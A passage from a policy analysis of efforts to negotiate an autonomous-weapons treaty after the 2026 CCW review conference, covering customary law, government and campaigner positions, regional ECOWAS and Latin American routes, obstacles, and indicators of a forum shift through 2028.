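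This would affect coalition operations but not a war that the United States fought alone, and it would have no effect on Russia or China. The effect also depends on how much Washington values its allies' cooperation. The cluster munitions treaty has such a clause, but the United States still sent those weapons to Ukraine.

### Customary law

A treaty can also contribute, slowly, to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. In its 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, the International Court of Justice said that state practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and must include the states whose interests the rule especially affects. For autonomous weapons, those states would include China, Russia and the United States. A state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can also avoid being bound by it. A customary ban on autonomous weapons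 is therefore unlikely for many years.

The treaty would more plausibly have a smaller effect, on the existing duty to take feasible precautions. If thirty member states' armies routinely limited how long their autonomous weapons searched and how far they flew, an army outside the treaty would find it harder to argue that such limits were not feasible. The members' practice would make the duty more specific, even for armies the treaty did not bind.

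### The SIPRI case against an all-or-nothing choice

Blanchard, the SIPRI researcher, thinks the debate over whether to have a treaty hides the choices governments are considering. Blanchard and a SIPRI colleague found that policymakers disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether they should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. They also disagree about whether a treaty, a political commitment or continued dialogue would do most to change states' behaviour.

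Governments also disagree about pace. Some want a comprehensive agreement because they fear that a modest one would close off anything stronger. Others prefer to go step by step and think a declaration or shared legal guidance is worth having even if nothing follows soon. Blanchard writes that governments reveal little of this in UN meetings, because speaking time is short, national policy is confidential and negotiators hold things back. Franker discussion might reveal more agreement than governments realise, or so many separate disagreements that a common position becomes harder to find.

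Supporters of a treaty answer that voluntary principles rarely constrain powerful states. Ploughshares reports that many countries in the Global South want binding rules for this reason. A diplomat from the CCW talks warned that armies would most likely test and use autonomous weapons in the Global South.

The record of voluntary texts supports this answer. More than 60 countries endorsed the American political declaration on military AI, but Ploughshares sees no sign that the current US administration intends to support it. China did not endorse a non-binding "blueprint for action" at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Creutz expects such texts to make more progress with the great powers than a treaty would, but is unsure whether the United States has moved closer to Russia's rejection of any regulation. Voluntary texts therefore do not guarantee that the major powers will take part, and governments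 can abandon them more easily than a treaty. Hegseth changed American landmine policy with a memo, whereas Poland had to wait six months to leave the landmine treaty.

According to Løvold, Russia and the United States objected at the November conference even to a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which is similar to the intermediate options Blanchard wants governments to discuss. Their objections showed that all-or-nothing thinking was not the main obstacle.

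Blanchard's argument is more useful for deciding what to do next. States that want strict rules could conclude a treaty among themselves and still work in the CCW on a looser text that the major powers might accept. But hesitant governments might sign the looser text and use it as an excuse to stay out of the treaty. The looser text could also make the weapons look acceptable. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban refused a weaker protocol in 2011 because they feared it would have that effect. A statement of common principles would carry less of that risk if it did not expressly permit any particular weapon.

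## Which states and campaigners are ready to leave the convention

Several campaigners want states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, but by early December 2026 no government seems to have publicly joined them or offered to host or lead a treaty conference. Nobody proposes withdrawing from the convention, since a government can negotiate elsewhere and remain a party, as Norway did over cluster munitions.

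In 2026 the delegations apparently went home without announcing separate talks, whereas Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 announced theirs as the review conference was ending. Two weeks is a short time, though, and governments usually sound out partners in private before they announce anything. The international press could also miss a minister's remark to a national parliament.

### Governments

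The table gives the last known positions of governments that might lead a separate process, and of three that support the CCW. The middle column includes statements from before the conference ended, because most of these governments have said little in public since.

| Government | Last known position | Where it would negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed a CCW protocol in October, then accepted the weaker mandate | Probably in the CCW until 2028 |
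| Norway | Said in September that it was aiming for a binding instrument | Undeclared |
| Pakistan | Warned on 17 November that the CCW's credibility was at stake | Undeclared |
| Costa Rica, the Philippines, Sierra Leone | No known statement since the conference | Undeclared |
| Switzerland | Welcomed the new mandate on 21 November | In the CCW |
| India, Russia | Opposed talks in other forums in September | Only in the CCW |

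The seven sponsors of the one-year plan would be the obvious states to lead a departure, but their conduct at the end of the talks suggests they will wait. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared ending up with nothing. After giving up so much for the mandate, they would find it awkward to abandon it before the expert group had met once.

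Norway has the most relevant experience. On 14 November, two days before the conference opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged the government to prepare a separate process. The government could reasonably have replied then that it wanted to see the result first, but it no longer has that reason to wait.

Pakistan is less likely to help found a treaty outside the convention. It is one of the parties that declared themselves ready to negotiate, but it never joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Costa Rica, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria have each hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons since 2023. Those meetings produced declarations and summaries rather than treaty articles, and the four hosts have not yet asked governments to negotiate.

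Switzerland chaired the November talks and has an interest in the mandate's success. B.T.'s *Manglende enighed om forbud mod dræberrobotter skuffer organisationer* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, saw progress despite American and Russian reluctance.

### The UN and the ICRC

Three days after the conference, the UN Security Council debated how new technology is changing war. António Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He also called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to the Syrian state news agency's *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026). The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the same debate that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control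 (*ICRC president*, Spoljaric, 2026).

Earlier in 2026, both institutions had asked the CCW's parties to start the negotiations. Deen reports that Guterres, in a video message, urged the review conference to move towards negotiating "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In September the ICRC had cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and others. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials at the forum called for treaty talks to begin at the November conference.

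The CCW's parties have since refused to accept even the word "negotiate", so they are unlikely to satisfy an appeal for urgent negotiations before 2028. Supporters of another forum can fairly quote Guterres and the ICRC on the urgency, but a call for negotiations does not imply support for leaving the CCW.

### Campaigners

On the day the conference ended, Magnus Løvold of Lex International made the clearest call for a change of forum, writing that states would now have to pursue protection from these weapons "elsewhere". Paul Hannon, a reader, commented under the article that pathways to a treaty still exist "but they do not lead through the CCW". Neither named a host or a preferred route.

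In a Norwegian radio interview that Løvold quotes, Herlofson said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States agreed to any legal restrictions in the CCW. She wanted Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the treaties of 1997 and 2008. A parallel process is easier for a cautious government to accept, since it could keep attending the expert group while it prepared a conference of its own.

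Stop Killer Robots has not chosen a forum. In its August briefing, it argued that if some states refuse to take part, those "that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless". It would therefore accept a treaty without the major powers, though its first choice was a CCW protocol. After the conference, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay puts civilians at risk.

Human Rights Watch recommended a process outside the CCW as early as 2022. It was still pressing the CCW to act in 2026. Four days before the conference, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". It would probably support a separate process quickly if a government started one.

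The Future of Life Institute was hopeful in September, when it cosponsored the New York forum, but in November its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the CCW's consensus principle for the result. His criticism implies that states need a different voting rule, which they are most likely to find outside the CCW, but his published remarks do not propose an alternative forum.

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects states to wait. Speaking in a personal capacity, he told Deen that the most committed states are "increasingly prepared" to go outside the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks a new "Oslo Process" depends on whether the 2027–2028 talks achieve anything and, if they do not, on whether the majority is willing to act. Rauf named no governments, and none has publicly confirmed his account.

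Creutz similarly argued in May 2026, before the parties renewed the expert group's work, that states should support the group until its mandate ended and value new approaches outside the UN if it failed to deliver. The group's mandate now runs until 2028, so following that advice would mean two more years of work in Geneva.

### The regional route

West African and Latin American governments have gone further in their declarations than most of Europe. Creutz writes that Sierra Leone is leading an effort within the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) to ban autonomous weapons through a regional treaty. In Freetown in 2024, the bloc's members issued a communiqué saying that terrorism, criminal networks and armed conflict make Africa especially vulnerable to these weapons. Creutz adds that African states also support the UN's efforts to regulate them, so a regional ban would not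 replace a global treaty.

The Belén communiqué, named after the Costa Rican town where states adopted it in 2023, commits all 33 independent Latin American and Caribbean states to pursuing an international treaty on autonomous weapons. But the region has no plan of its own comparable to West Africa's.

Both documents are only political commitments. Argentina, for example, must be among the 33 but abstained on the 2025 UN resolution. A regional treaty would bind its members more firmly, but no draft of a West African treaty seems to have appeared.

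ECOWAS has written a regional weapons treaty before. Its members declared a moratorium on small arms in 1998, turned it into a binding convention in 2006 and brought the convention into force in 2009. A regional ban on autonomous weapons could similarly stop members from buying them or letting foreign forces station them on their territory. But the small arms process took a discouraging eleven years, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which are all fighting insurgencies, left the bloc in January 2025. Mali and Niger had already voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

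Latin America has already used a regional treaty to obtain commitments from outside powers. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from the region, and a separate protocol commits nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use them against the treaty's members. All five recognised nuclear powers had joined the protocol by 1979. A regional treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar protocol. Outside powers with no plans to fight in the region would give up little by signing it, but for the same reason it would hardly affect their weapons programmes.

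The two regions could contribute more to a global treaty than to separate regional ones. The twelve remaining members of ECOWAS and the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean total 45. If a treaty required forty ratifications, as the landmine ban did, and all 45 ratified it, they could bring it into force without any European government. Such a treaty would include few major arms producers, but its founders would not have to wait for NATO to agree.

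Creutz thinks states may find regional agreements easier to reach than global ones, but Europe is an exception because the EU has no authority over military matters and its members disagree with one another.

### What holds governments back

The new mandate gives every hesitant government a respectable reason to wait. The expert group will meet in March 2027 and must produce a complete instrument. A foreign minister who proposed a rival conference now would have to explain why the group should not get a chance first. The case for waiting will weaken if the first sessions go badly.

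Disagreement within NATO and the EU makes it harder to assemble a core group. Estonia objects to a treaty, Creutz writes, and Finland supports the two-tier approach but has not said clearly whether it wants a treaty. Creutz describes France and Germany as pushing hard for regulation, but in November neither insisted on a binding protocol. Britain and Türkiye resisted binding rules. By contrast, Britain, France and Germany all endorsed the goal of a binding ban when Norway opened its talks on cluster munitions in 2007.

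Governments also fear restraining themselves while their rivals do not. In Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, Ruben Brekelmans, speaking as Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". In this game theory problem, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, so both refuse, although both would be safer if both accepted it. The United States had endorsed the commitments made at earlier international summits on responsible military AI, but both it and China declined to sign the 2026 commitments. According to the article, this made other countries more hesitant.

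The risk of being bound by limits that an enemy has not accepted is a better argument against unconditional limits than against negotiating outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could copy the CCW's exception for wars against states that have not accepted a protocol. This would reassure governments near Russia, but it would also weaken the treaty in the wars where civilians most need it.

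Money and staff are also a constraint. The main conferences on cluster munitions took about 23 working days, and a similar process outside the convention would add about that many to delegations' ten days with the expert group in 2027. The seven sponsors would have a weak case for objecting on these grounds, because Løvold reports that they had asked for 25 days of negotiations in Geneva that year and they must have expected to staff them. But governments with one disarmament diplomat and no travel budget would struggle to attend, and a host would have to pay for many of them.

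### Signs of a change of forum

Some of these events have fixed dates, and supporters could bring about the first two at any time.

| Date | Event | What would show a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Any time | A core group's declaration | Governments name a host, a first meeting and a binding treaty as the goal |
| Any time | A written Article 8 proposal | The UN Secretary-General asks all parties whether they want a conference |
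| 1–5 March 2027 | The expert group's first session | Russia blocks the agenda and supporters respond with plans for other talks |
| 30 August–3 September 2027 | Its second session | Supporters refuse further deletions and say where they will take the draft |
| October–December 2027 | The General Assembly's regular session | A resolution convenes treaty talks and allows the negotiators to vote |
| Late 2028 | The end of the mandate | A party blocks a binding result and supporters submit the draft elsewhere |

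A declaration by a core group would be the strongest sign of readiness to leave, because its members would be committing money and reputation to a date. An Article 8 proposal would show that supporters were willing to confront the objectors, but only within the convention. In the Assembly, a resolution that "decides to convene" a conference would matter more than one that "calls upon" the CCW's parties to negotiate. A resolution of the latter kind passed in committee in October 2026 with 163 votes and did not change the forum.

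In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. If the next joint statement omits those three words, its signatories will have left open the option of negotiating elsewhere.

Supporters who want a separate treaty before the CCW talks reach their 2028 deadline would have to hold a first conference by about September 2027, if negotiations took fifteen months, as they did for cluster munitions. A decision by the Assembly that autumn would come too late, so a host government would have to send invitations by the middle of 2027.
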